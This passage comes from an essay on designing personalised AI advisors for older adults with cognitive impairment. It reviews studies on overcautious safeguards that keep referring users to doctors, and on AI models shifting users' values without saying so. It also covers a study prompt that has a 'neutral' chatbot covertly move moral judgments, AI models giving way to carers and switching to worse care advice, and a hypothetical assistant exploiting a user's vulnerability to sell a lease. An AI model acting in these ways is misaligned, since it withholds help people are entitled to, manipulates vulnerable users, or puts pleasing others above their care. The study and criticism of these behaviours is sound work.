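An assistant can be so careful to respect Rosa's freedom that it doesn't help her. Suppose it shows her two leases, explains both fairly and waits. She can't keep the terms in mind, so she picks the one she saw first, or puts off the decision until both flats have gone. The assistant would record either outcome as her free choice.

Insisting that people choose can itself be paternalistic. Sunstein (2017), in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, points out that people often prefer not to choose, and that institutions that make them choose override that preference. The surgical patient might ask the assistant which of two home-care agencies it would pick. If it answers that only she can decide, it disregards her decision to take advice and holds her to an ideal of independence she has just declined.

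Taking people at their word can also fail them. The man with moderate dementia insists that he cooks every day, although nobody has used his stove for months. If the assistant believes him and cancels his meal deliveries, he will go hungry, even though the assistant recorded his consent. A parent in Tyshka and colleagues' study said that her daughter sits and waits for somebody to notice when she needs something. An assistant that only answers requests would not help her. Rosa might well have lost her savings if her assistant had responded to the caller's story about the "safe account" with a balanced summary of bank fraud.

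Companies can easily overlook this failure because users who give up leave little trace, whereas those who meet too much interference may complain, as several did to Meng and colleagues. Cautious answers also protect the company. One man told the researchers that his system always sent him to a doctor when he only wanted a general idea. That may have suited whoever was liable for the advice, but it didn't answer his question.

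The assistant should give a recommendation when someone asks for one, and offer one when they are stuck. If Rosa has looked at the same two leases on three mornings, it could say, "Would it help if I told you which one seems to fit what you've said?" She can also let it make small decisions, such as which day to visit and which bus to take. The man with the unused stove should keep getting meals unless he refuses them, because an unwanted lunch would harm him much less than no lunch.

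### Safeguards in use

Meng and colleagues studied how safeguards work in AI products that people with cognitive impairment already use, including health chatbots, memory training, health-management apps and conversational companions. Their interviews covered 45 people aged 60 or over, 22 with mild impairment, 12 with moderate and 11 with severe. They spoke directly to 31 of them and relied on carers for the other 14. The carers were doctors and relatives, though the paper lists seven of each in one place and six doctors and eight relatives in another.

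From the transcripts, the researchers identified five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What people encountered | What some disliked |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | Hedged answers and referrals to a doctor | Too little information for everyday questions |
| Human oversight embedding | A second person's face scan to change a reminder | Approval for things they could decide |
| Cognitive engagement maintenance | Step-by-step questions to help them remember | More questions when they were already tired |
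| Human–AI relationship regulation | Limits on long chats | Interruptions when AI was easier to talk to than people |
| Risk transparency and control | Recording notices, and settings a relative controlled | Warnings they couldn't understand |

Of the five mechanisms, Meng and colleagues class only cognitive engagement as enabling, because it keeps people involved in understanding and judging. For example, one man who had lost his medicine found it after the system asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before. The other four protect people by limiting what the AI says or what users can do alone.

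Almost everyone with mild impairment, and many people with moderate impairment, described some conflict with these safeguards. One man objected to consulting his family about things he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A woman said the accessibility features had become barriers, because tasks she used to manage alone now took many steps and involved other people. Each safeguard might have been tolerable on its own, but she faced them all at once.

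Such complaints were almost absent from the accounts of people with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues conclude that protective safeguards may be necessary for this group but can restrict people with milder impairment. They suggest several reasons for the lack of complaints. People with severe impairment used AI less and expected less of it, and carers often chose the options and clicked for them. Some may no longer have been able to object; one carer said, "She just does whatever she's told." Others may have been content. A man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry, but that it now suited him.

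The half of the conclusion about severe impairment is much weaker, because everyone the researchers interviewed directly had mild or moderate impairment. They also interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't follow how anyone's views changed as their condition got worse. They didn't measure whether the safeguards prevented any harm. The study does give good evidence that people with mild impairment can feel demeaned by features their carers find reassuring.

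Meng and colleagues recommend adjusting the safeguards to each user, based on clinical assessments and signs such as slow replies, confusion or frustration. This is a reasonable way to adjust the format of a conversation, but a risky way to decide who needs someone else's approval, because when few users need protection, most of those flagged will not need it. It seems safer to base the approval requirement on the decision. Almost anyone can change a reminder without a relative's face scan, unless it is for a medicine with strict hours, but a lease may deserve a second person's review whoever is signing it. They also want users to know which decisions trigger oversight and to be able to say which ones they feel competent to make themselves.

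### Carers as overseers

Relatives often know things that no assistant could work out. One parent in Tyshka and colleagues' study said a new support worker took six months to realise that her son was left-handed, despite being told at the start. Carers can also be held to account, which is why a doctor in Meng and colleagues' study valued human oversight.

But carers have their own pressures. Parents told Tyshka and colleagues that when time was short, they took over tasks their children could do, and some admitted that their own limiting beliefs held their children back. The researchers did not interview the adult children, who might have added more.

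*Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants could intervene in someone else's choice. They did so over 60 per cent less often when that person was fully informed. Grossmann's theory also describes how people with this power can use others' mistakes to justify intervening. The participants weren't carers, but the result suggests a practical step. Before Rosa's niece comments on a decision, the assistant could, with Rosa's permission, show the niece what Rosa has understood.

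A conflict of interest can bias advice either way. The niece may favour sheltered housing because she would worry less and visit less often. If she expects to inherit the house, she may prefer that Rosa stay in it rather than spend money on rent. So the assistant can't spot self-interest from the advice alone, and anyone who stands to gain should not be the only overseer.

Users and carers want different things from oversight. In Meng and colleagues' interviews, users stressed their own judgement and dignity, while carers stressed controlling risk. If a system requires a carer's approval for routine matters, the carer's preference prevails before anyone has discussed the disagreement.

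Oversight also reduces privacy. Some of the health apps could send abnormal readings straight to carers as well as to the user. One man who knew that his conversations were recorded said, "I don't dare to say everything." If Rosa thinks her niece reads her messages, she may never tell the assistant that she finds her niece's visits exhausting, which could be the most useful information it gets about where she should live.

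Rosa should therefore choose who sees what. She might let her niece know about falls but ask a friend to help with money. Before the assistant alerts anyone, it should tell her what it will say, and it should send a short message instead of the whole conversation. She can agree in advance to an exception for emergencies. She also needs a second contact, because the first may be the problem, as Jess's son was. If her niece asks the assistant to put Elm Court at the top of every list, the assistant should tell Rosa.

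### Advice is not permission to act

A user who welcomes advice may still not want the assistant to act on it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 121 people in the United States and Britain, who filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read three chatbots' advice on eight everyday dilemmas. The researchers used each person's answers to decide which option that person's values favoured.

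In one example, someone who cares most about family has to choose between a promotion and more time with their children. A chatbot that matched this priority in both its decision and its reason advised keeping the family time, because being there is how they care for their children. Another matched it only in the decision. It also advised keeping the family time, but because refusing the promotion now would leave them free for a bigger job later. A third matched it only in the reason, and advised taking the promotion because the money would support the family.

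In 40 per cent of cases, participants chose to consult the chatbot that matched only their reasons. They chose the one that matched both their reasons and their decision in 31 per cent, and the one that matched only their decision in 29 per cent. This may mean that people like to hear a case for the other side in terms they accept. But the researchers inferred the "matching" decision from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do, so some of the family-minded participants may have wanted the promotion.

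Participants then considered new tasks, and this time they could refuse all three chatbots. They refused 12 per cent of the time when the chatbot would only give advice, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. The advice and action figures are directly comparable because both covered the same six tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants, but drafting involved different situations. The preference for the chatbot that matched only their reasons also disappeared, although participants could no longer see what each chatbot would say.

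People with the strongest preferences between competing values refused drafts most often, 41 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for those with the weakest. Even when a chatbot was built to match their values, people did not always let it act for them. All the choices were hypothetical, and the study did not focus on people with cognitive impairment.

This supports asking Rosa's permission separately for each stronger role the assistant takes on. If she agrees to hear advice about flats, the assistant still has to ask before it drafts a message to the manager, and again before it sends anything. A single consent form on the first day would mean fewer questions for her, but she may not remember signing it.

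The assistant should also give her a reason based on what she cares about. If she cares about sleep and it recommends Mill House for its alarm system, the recommendation may be right, but she won't know to reconsider when a nightclub opens next door. But an argument from her own values is more likely to persuade her, which makes unintended influence harder to notice.

### A threshold for recommending

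How confident the assistant should be before it recommends something depends on how much a right recommendation would help and how much a wrong one would harm. Suppose Rosa will follow whatever it recommends, and that a right recommendation is worth 10 to her, a wrong one −30, and no recommendation 0. If *p* is the assistant's confidence that its recommendation is right, the expected value of recommending is 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*). This is above zero only when *p* is more than 30/40, so the assistant should recommend something only when it is more than 75 per cent confident.

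If she can reverse a wrong choice and so lose only 5, the threshold falls to 5/15, or 33 per cent. In general, the threshold is the loss from a wrong recommendation divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a right one. At 69 per cent confidence, the assistant could suggest a building for a two-night stay, but it should not recommend selling the house.

The weakest assumption is that silence has a value of zero. If Rosa would choose badly without help and lose 6 on average, a recommendation only has to do better than that, so the threshold for the costly decision drops from 75 to 60 per cent. If she would choose well alone and gain 4, the threshold rises to 85 per cent. The assistant could also, for example, ask another question or arrange a visit, and either may be worth more than a recommendation today.

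The lower threshold can mislead as well. An assistant that is 34 per cent confident is wrong about two times in three. If there are only two flats and one of them must be right, it should recommend the other. With several flats, the expected gains still exceed the losses, but only slightly. Over 100 such recommendations, 34 right ones would gain 340 and 66 wrong ones would lose 330. Rosa might reasonably stop listening, or she might keep following the advice and spend the autumn cancelling things.

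She also has to be able to cancel them. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that she forgets or can't face the phone call, and that the loss is then the full 30. The average loss from a wrong recommendation rises from 5 to 15, and the threshold from 33 to 60 per cent.

All these figures depend on the assistant knowing how confident it should be. If it overestimates how reliable Rosa's answers are, two matching answers can wrongly push its confidence over the 75 per cent threshold. The 10 and the 30 are also uncertain, because they describe how much the outcomes matter to Rosa, which the assistant is still trying to find out. Her niece might rate the harm of a fall at 100.

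The calculation also gives no weight to Rosa making the decision herself. A designer could add a penalty for interfering with her choice. If a default or a refusal counts as a loss of 5 to her whether or not the assistant is right, the threshold for the higher-stakes decision rises from 75 to 87.5 per cent. But raising the threshold doesn't settle whether the assistant may overrule her. If Rosa understands the danger of the stairs and still wants to stay at home, a 95 per cent chance that she will regret it is a good reason to tell her so, perhaps twice, but the assistant should still send the form that takes her name off the waiting list.

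## Keeping the assistant from changing what the user values

A threshold for recommending treats Rosa's values as fixed. But the assistant could gradually change what she wants, because it talks to her most mornings, reads her old answers back to her and suggests what they have in common. Its advice would then seem to fit her better each month, even though it had learned nothing new about her.

### How a wrong description comes true

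An advisor that tries to describe a user's values and apply them to new decisions may end up determining those values. Lang calls this the interference problem. People often give machines more authority than they deserve, a tendency known as automation bias. A user who thinks the advisor is cleverer than they are, or knows more about them than they do, may accept a false claim about themselves and then act on it until it becomes true.

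Suppose the assistant tells Rosa that she is a sociable person who has got out of the habit of socialising. She has never thought so, but it sounds plausible and rather nice. She repeats it to her niece, goes to the lunch club and chooses Elm Court. A year later everything in her profile supports the description, and she may be happy there. But she might have been happier somewhere quiet, and the assistant was supposed to base its advice on the values she already had.

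Most people can check a description like this against what they remember about themselves. Rosa remembers less than the assistant has on file, so she would be checking the assistant's description against the assistant's own notes. Lang mentions Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease in a well-known thought experiment, who trusts his notebook as other people trust their memory, but Otto wrote his notes himself. The barrister remembers plenty, but if the assistant tells him that his family comes first, he will agree at once because he would like it to be true.

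Rosa's own answers could also seem to confirm a wrong description. Suppose she really puts privacy first, but the assistant has told her that she puts company first. Some of her later answers just follow what it told her, and the rest are as reliable as usual. With invented percentages, this is how often she would appear to confirm the mistake:

| Answers that follow the assistant's description | If her other answers are 80% reliable | If her other answers are 60% reliable |
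|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% |
| One in five | 36% | 52% |
| Two in five | 52% | 64% |

If an assistant has a mistaken description of what a user values, and more than half of her answers confirm it, asking more questions tends to make the assistant more confident in the mistake. If her other answers are 80 per cent reliable, this happens once about 38 per cent of her answers follow the description. If they are 60 per cent reliable, it takes only about 17 per cent. The risk is therefore greatest for users whose answers are less reliable.

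Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would object, much as Liu and colleagues did, that Rosa has no untouched values for the assistant to protect. They add that asking about a preference can change it. For example, people like a medical treatment better when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the odds are the same. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak.

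This seems right, and Lang accepts that an advisor with no influence would be useless. But a designer can still give Rosa some protection by trying to stop the assistant from repeatedly pushing her in one direction she didn't choose, and by keeping records that would let somebody notice if it did.

### When a chatbot argues back

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* tested how easily a chatbot's arguments change people's moral judgments. In the study, 56 younger and 74 older adults judged two "trolley" cases. In the first, pulling a switch would make a runaway trolley kill one person instead of five. In the second, the only way to save the five was to push a man off a footbridge into its path. The experimenter then reminded participants of their answers and showed them a video of ChatGPT producing arguments for the opposite view. Participants read the arguments aloud and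 judged both cases again.

About 32 per cent reversed their judgment in the switch case and 37 per cent in the footbridge case. Older people reversed more often than younger people (39 against 23 per cent in the switch case, and 41 against 32 per cent in the footbridge case), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the footbridge case, older people who reversed scored lower on nine of ten cognitive subtests than those who did not, but there was no such link in the switch case. People who found a judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it, but their general trust in AI made no detectable difference.

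The researchers call their tests exploratory because they did not preregister them. The study had no comparison with arguments from a human, and no group that answered twice without hearing an argument. Some reversals might therefore have happened anyway, since people's answers can vary. Nobody in the study had dementia, and the older group's average IQ was well above the norm for their age. Few people have settled views on whether to push a man off a footbridge in a moral dilemma, and those who changed their minds may have done so because they heard a good argument.

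The footbridge result still raises a concern about co-reasoning, in which the advisor protects users by challenging them. Someone who struggles to keep their own reasons in mind may give in to a well-organised challenge, whether or not it is right.

### Influence without a recommendation

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether an assistant that never says what to do is safer. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas from an online forum. One was about whether to take a better-paid job in another city, which would mean leaving a place the person and their partner liked. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner", without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 participants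 read a fixed summary of the considerations, which the researchers had made from the same three models' output.

After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. Those who had talked to a model moved towards personal goals and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points more on a six-point scale than those who had read the summary. The effect was small to medium and occurred with all three models. Most of the shift came from higher scores for values such as achievement and power. How much people liked or trusted the model did not predict how far they moved, so asking users whether they trust an assistant would not reveal its influence.

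The shift had nearly disappeared by the third dilemma, which participants handled without AI. This is reassuring about lasting change, but less so about decisions made during the conversation. It also gives some support to waiting overnight before acting on advice. However, the conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time may explain part of the effect. Participants were also advising strangers, and only eight were 65 or older.

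The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later, whereas neutral chats had none. Users may not feel pressured. The prompt printed in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes the chatbot as an empathetic coach with a "neutral position", then instructs it to raise or lower the user's rating of an immoral event by asking questions and drawing comparisons, without judging the user. A gentle question could shift Rosa's judgments in the same way.

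### What personal details add

A personalised advisor can also use what it knows about the user in its arguments. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, separated two kinds of personalisation. They asked 240 people to rank three unnamed drug companies as investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The researchers chose companies that people could sensibly rank in any order, and the AI argued for an order assigned in advance.

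For some participants, the AI matched its style to their personality, for instance by sounding livelier with extraverts. This had no reliable effect on the rankings. For others, the AI tied every argument to their values and to a fact about their life, such as their job, age or income. People who received these personal arguments were more likely to change their ranking (59 per cent, compared with 35 per cent of the rest) and moved further towards the AI's order.

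They noticed the personalisation and said that it had influenced them more, but they did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or more correct. The effect persisted despite this awareness, and even though the AI had reminded everyone from time to time that the decision was theirs. An exploratory analysis suggested that people who knew less about investing were easier to influence, which would be a concern for Rosa, who has never chosen sheltered housing before.

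The assistant can still mention Rosa's sleep when it compares two bedrooms, because sleep is relevant to that choice. It doesn't need to bring up her late husband, her age or her pension.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice. They followed it more often when the model had detailed information about them.

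### Deferring and weighing reasons

Changing one's mind after advice is harmless, and often sensible, if one has weighed the reasons. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examines whether people weigh the reasons or simply defer to the AI, using everyday dilemmas in which a person could act selfishly or help someone else.

In the first study, participants read advice written by a language model but labelled as coming from either an AI or a human philosopher. They rated the human as more trustworthy but found both equally persuasive. In the second, participants met a chatbot that had earlier given either sensible or irrelevant advice, and it was equally persuasive either way. In the third, the chatbot supported its recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons were no more persuasive than giving none, and absurd ones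 may have been less persuasive.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply as it comes and accept it if it seems good enough. In the third study, people who received a bare recommendation may instead have thought of good reasons for themselves. Either way, the only check that seemed to work was noticing that a reason was absurd. If Rosa had forgotten what she said about noise, a reason for choosing Elm Court that contradicted it would not look absurd to her.

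### Agreeing too easily

Making the assistant more agreeable to avoid these problems leads to the opposite error, *sycophancy*, which is agreement that pleases the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If Rosa says on a gloomy afternoon that she is a burden to everyone, a sycophantic assistant might praise her for thinking of her niece and start looking for places for her to move to. It may also record "doesn't want to be a burden" in her profile as one of her values and remind her of it the following week, which could prolong a passing mood.

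The person the assistant pleases may also be a carer. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) built 450 cases from clinical guidelines about older adults, children and animals. In each, a simulated carer asked an AI advisor about a patient's care over up to five turns. The carer sometimes asked a neutral question and sometimes wanted an option that the guidelines showed to be worse for the patient. The researchers counted how often advisors that had answered the neutral question appropriately switched to inappropriate advice.

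When the carer wanted the worse option, the six models tested in all three areas switched their advice more often than in neutral conversations, by 10 to 51 percentage points. Most of the effect came after the first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7 per cent of these cases at first, in 42 per cent after one more message from the carer, and in 70 per cent by the fifth turn. In neutral conversations it reached about 19 per cent. Carers changed the advice most often when they combined their preference with practical difficulties. GPT-5.6 Sol switched in 65 per cent of those cases, compared with 34 per cent when the carer stated only the preference.

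In 112 of the cases about older adults, the researchers also tested a version in which the patient, rather than an adult child, asked for the worse option. Overall, this made no clear difference to how much the models gave way. It should matter who asks, because a patient who understands a risk may choose to take it, but her son has no right to make that choice for her. When talking to carers, the models often carried on without asking what the patient wanted.

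The study is seriously limited because language models both played the carers and judged the advice. However, two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations and also found more switching when the carer wanted the worse option. The cases were clinical, with a published guideline to define good care, whereas no guideline can determine whether Rosa should live at Elm Court. Even so, her niece could easily write, "I finish at six and Mill House is an hour away." Her concern about the journey is reasonable, but the assistant should not record it as a fact about Rosa.

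Making the assistant firmer would reduce sycophancy but could increase interference, since it would argue more with people who give way easily. Better evidence about what Rosa wants helps with both problems. The assistant should ask Rosa for her own view before discussing her niece's, and record the two views in separate entries.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Lang would let users choose how much an advisor influences them, with a cautious default for those who have no strong opinion. A cautious advisor sticks to factual claims and states them as neutrally as it can. That default suits Rosa, but it isn't enough on its own, since the "thinking partners" were cautious too. The evidence for the safeguards below is mostly indirect.

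The assistant should show the source of every claim it makes about the user. If it tells Rosa that she values company, it should add, "On 4 March I asked whether you'd like lunch with the others, and you said yes," so that she can check the claim and see how little evidence supports it. The experiments on personalised arguments and moral advice give no reason to expect that a label alone will protect her. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of biased writing assistants in which warnings did not reduce the assistants' influence. Sources will probably help more if someone with a better memory, such as a friend Rosa has chosen, looks through them with her.

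The profile should also keep the user's words apart from the assistant's inferences, which is difficult. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people's written advice shared more words with their own conversation than with someone else's about the same dilemma with the same model. If the assistant talks about "independence" on Monday and Rosa uses the word on Wednesday, she may have picked it up from the assistant. The profile should record who used a word first and give more weight to phrases Rosa used before the assistant suggested anything.

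Varying the order of options has better support, because position affects choices even when the options are identical, as it did with the stockings. Kanwal and Tran also cite surveys in which the order of the questions changed the answers. The assistant should therefore also vary the order in which it raises considerations. If it always mentions safety first and the garden last, swapping the photographs will not help much. Changing the order can reveal its effect on the user's choice but doesn't remove it.

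Presenting the opposing case could help or harm. The trolley experiment gave people only the case against their own answer, and about a third reversed. It would be safer to give Rosa both cases together, at the same length, before she answers. Both can start from something she cares about. For example, an assistant could say that Elm Court has people to eat with, and that at home she has neighbours who have known her for thirty years. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write similar arguments when preparing the dilemmas for their study of advisors. It argued for each option from each of two competing values, in at most 50 words each time. This shows that a model can write such pairs, but not that they reduce its influence. A short text that a person has checked may also be safer than a live discussion, since the live discussions shifted people's values more than the fixed summaries did.

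Finally, somebody should audit the value profile for drift, meaning gradual change that the assistant may have caused. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out criteria for spotting such influence in real conversations. The criteria require the user to link their regret or discomfort to something the AI said, for example by complaining that it talked them into a moral view. Signs of a genuine change include pushing back and feeling clearer afterwards. These criteria are sensible for articulate users, but Rosa may not remember the conversation that changed her mind, and she rarely pushes back on anything.

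An audit for Rosa needs answers that the assistant has not influenced. The assistant could ask about her values before saying anything about them on some mornings, and after reading out its description of them on others. If her answers fit the description better when she has just heard it, the assistant is probably influencing them. But if reading out a wrong description raises the share of answers that confirm it from 40 to 52 per cent, as in the second row of the earlier table, detecting that difference reliably would take about 530 answers. Collecting them would take nearly nine months at two questions a morning, and Rosa may change for other reasons in that time.

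A developer with thousands of users could collect that many answers in a day. It could also check whether users' profiles tend to move in the same direction after they start using the assistant, as people's values did after talking to all three models. One user who becomes more interested in achievement may have changed for other reasons, but if most users do, the assistant is a likely cause. The audit should collect answers both straight after a conversation and on a later day. A shift that fades overnight calls for a pause before decisions, but a lasting one calls for changes to the assistant.

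### What European law forbids

These safeguards work only if the developer wants them to. In his reply to Queloz, Lang says his design would rule out interference by third parties if developers followed it, but admits that it is hard to verify that a "personalised" advisor is not covertly promoting someone else's values.

The European Union's AI Act forbids some of the worst cases. Article 5(1)(b), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. The distortion can be the system's objective or only its effect, so good intentions are no defence. Fines can reach €35 million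 or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose an assistant learned that Rosa agrees to almost anything after 3 p.m. and used this to sell her a ruinous lease. If she lived in the EU, this would very probably break the EU AI Act, though the Act would not cover a system supplied and used only in Britain.

The rule does not cover, or only arguably covers, much of what this section describes. The barrister is neither disabled nor poor, and the rule does not list low self-insight as a vulnerability. The surgical patient may not qualify either, because the Act borrows a definition of disability that refers to long-term impairments. The rule concerns distorted behaviour and significant harm, so it does not cover an assistant that slowly changes what Rosa cares about while she goes on living comfortably. Sycophancy is harder to classify, since a model that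 agrees with a carer may cause serious harm without exploiting anyone's vulnerability in the sense the Act requires.

Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques whoever the target is, but it too applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm. Neither ban requires a developer to show users where a claim about them came from. If the assistant persuades Rosa that she has always been sociable, and she moves to a pleasant building full of people, the assistant has probably not broken either ban.

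## Preventing harmful dependence

An assistant that never misleads Rosa can still harm her if she comes to need it for things she could do herself, or sees less of her niece because of it. But needing something isn't harmful in itself. Nobody would suggest that Rosa stop relying on her glasses, on bus drivers who know the route or on her niece's memory for birthdays.

### The case for relying on help

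Wilkinson and Levy (2024) argue in *Scaffolding informed consent* that everyone makes decisions with outside help, usually without noticing. In a couple, one partner may remember the bills and the other the birthdays. Most people believe they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it, perhaps because they count what other people know as their own knowledge. People also rely on others for the content of their values. Someone may be firmly committed to equality but have only a vague idea of what it requires, and leave people they trust to fill in the details.

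Wilkinson and Levy call such supports scaffolds. They see other people as part of the reasoning itself, not just as sources of advice. A doctor who clears the room so that a patient can decide alone may therefore take away the support she needs to apply her own values. They discuss a recently divorced woman of 43 with breast cancer. She may previously have turned to her husband with big decisions. Her doctor would ask whom she has talked to about such decisions in the past and encourage her to find that kind of support again, but the choice would stay with her.

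Wilkinson and Levy accept that relatives can also pressure someone into acting on values that aren't hers. Telling a scaffold from pressure takes close knowledge of a person's life, which professionals rarely have. This is a serious gap, because without a way to tell the two apart, people could excuse almost any dependence by calling it a scaffold. Still, a designer can accept the practical point without the stronger claim about reasoning. If Rosa decides better with notes, taking them away makes her less autonomous on almost any view.

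Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, apply this approach to the use of language models in medical consent. A patient would first discuss her goals with her doctor, then go home and put questions to a consent app for as long as she liked. The app would help her work out what her values imply for each treatment, and put technical explanations into words she could use with her family. It would then write a report of her questions and any gaps in her understanding, which the doctor would go through with her before taking her consent.

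Allen and colleagues consider the objection that patients might lose the ability to manage without such help, which they call "autonomy atrophy". They compare it with Socrates's complaint, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, that writing would weaken people's memories. The benefits of writing far outweighed any such loss, and they suggest that some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable if patients decide better with the technology than they did without it. They present no trial and call for research on what happens to people's skills. The comparison also leaves out the important difference that a company can change Rosa's assistant overnight or close it down, whereas a book stays the same.

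### When reliance does harm

Reliance on AI advice is harmful when it makes the user worse off, less capable, or less free to stop using it. Designers can look for five signs of this.

| Sign of harm | How it might happen | What would not count |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill the user could have kept | The assistant makes all Rosa's phone calls, and after a year she can't face the phone | Losing a skill that illness would have taken anyway |
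| Losing human contact | The assistant pays the bills that her niece used to come round to pay | Fewer visits that neither of them wanted |
| Being unable to leave | Only one company's software can read two years of her notes | Staying because the assistant is useful |
| Exposure to the provider | The provider earns commission from Elm Court, or closes at a month's notice | Paying a fee to a provider with no stake in her choice |
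| Reliance the user would reject on reflection | The barrister would be ashamed to learn how often he asks it what to say to his wife | Reliance he knows about and accepts |

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, points out that losing a skill doesn't always disempower people. A sailor with GPS is no worse off for being unable to steer by the stars. They think the loss matters when people need the skill to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. This test seems too narrow for Rosa. She doesn't need to bake to exercise her judgement, but if the assistant orders cakes because that is easier, she loses something she enjoys.

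When an assistant takes over practical tasks, the loss of human contact is easy to miss because practical help is often the reason people see each other. If Rosa's niece comes on Sundays to do the bills and stays for lunch, an assistant that pays the bills saves the niece an hour, but she may stop coming for lunch. The assistant could instead sort the bills on Saturday and leave them for Rosa and her niece to go through together.

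To limit patients' exposure to the provider's interests, Allen and colleagues recommend that providers disclose their commercial relationships, that independent auditors check for biased recommendations, and that developers have no financial stake in what patients choose. They add that doctors have conflicts of interest too, and that auditors can examine software more systematically than they can a doctor's habits.

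### When the user can't easily reflect

Asking whether users would, on reflection, reject their reliance suits personalised advice because the user's own values decide what counts as harm. It is also the hardest test to apply to these users. Rosa would need extended deliberation to notice her reliance, remember what she could do before, imagine managing without the assistant, and weigh that against relying on it. The barrister could reflect at length, but he would probably conclude that he consults the assistant only to save time. Even people with neither limit may struggle, since Wilkinson and Levy observe that people typically lack insight into their own scaffolds.

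Designers can use other evidence in place of reflection, though each kind has a weakness. For example, Rosa might say on a good morning, "I don't want to end up talking to a machine all day." She would be able to think it over then, but she wouldn't yet know what the assistant would do for her. Her statement would help more if it specified which tasks she wants to keep doing and whom she wants to keep seeing.

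People can show distress without having to remember or argue anything. If Rosa is upset when her tablet breaks, she may have become attached to the chatbot, or she may simply not know when her next appointment is and be upset just as she would be if she lost her glasses. Noticing what calms her may help to tell these apart. She was missing the information if a paper calendar is enough, and the company if she keeps asking for the chatbot's voice. A lack of distress proves little, since Jess did not object to the laundry.

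A supporter may notice things the assistant can't, for example that Rosa no longer rings her friends. But Rosa's niece might approve of the assistant because it means fewer phone calls for her, or resent it because Rosa has stopped asking for her advice.

Any one of these signs could justify a small experiment, such as Rosa making her own phone calls for a week with help available. Cutting back help she still uses requires more evidence, ideally two kinds that agree. If she then objects, the help should resume.

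### Dependence in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A small language model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for three risks: that the AI would distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values. The researchers call these risks disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or what happened next.

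Severe cases of each risk were rare, and the most common, distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe risk was much more common, at about 8 per cent, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which are closer to what a personalised advisor would discuss.

The model also rated four factors that might amplify the risks: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The risks generally became more common as each factor became more severe, and so did signs that users had actually adopted a false belief or acted against their values.

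The conversations with the heaviest reliance included remarks such as "my brain cannot hold structure alone" and "should I shower or eat first". About a quarter of users with moderate or severe reliance seemed to have no working support from other people. Someone who says these things may really be unable to order the steps of a morning, and the AI's answer may help her wash and eat. A transcript can't show whether she has lost an ability through reliance or is using the AI to make up for one she lacks. Sharma and colleagues treat reliance as a possible risk factor for harm rather than as harm itself.

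They also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average, but the ratings fell below average when users had acted on the AI's words and showed signs of regret. A designer who took thumbs-up ratings as proof of healthy reliance would therefore reward some of the conversations that most need checking.

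The researchers also couldn't follow anyone's reliance over time, because they saw each conversation separately. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level is a large difference on a four-level scale.

### Trials of prolonged use

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to very friendly. They adjusted the model's internal workings to vary how strongly it behaved as if it wanted a relationship, for instance by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing an interest in the user. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

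At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others on a 100-point scale, but the advantage shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over the same weeks, sadness at the end of conversations increased, and did so faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking". So if Rosa says she wants to keep talking to the assistant, she may not be enjoying it much.

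Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health, and participants found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the others. An assistant for Rosa can therefore be polite and warm without pretending to miss her, and the trial gives no reason to think its advice would be less helpful as a result.

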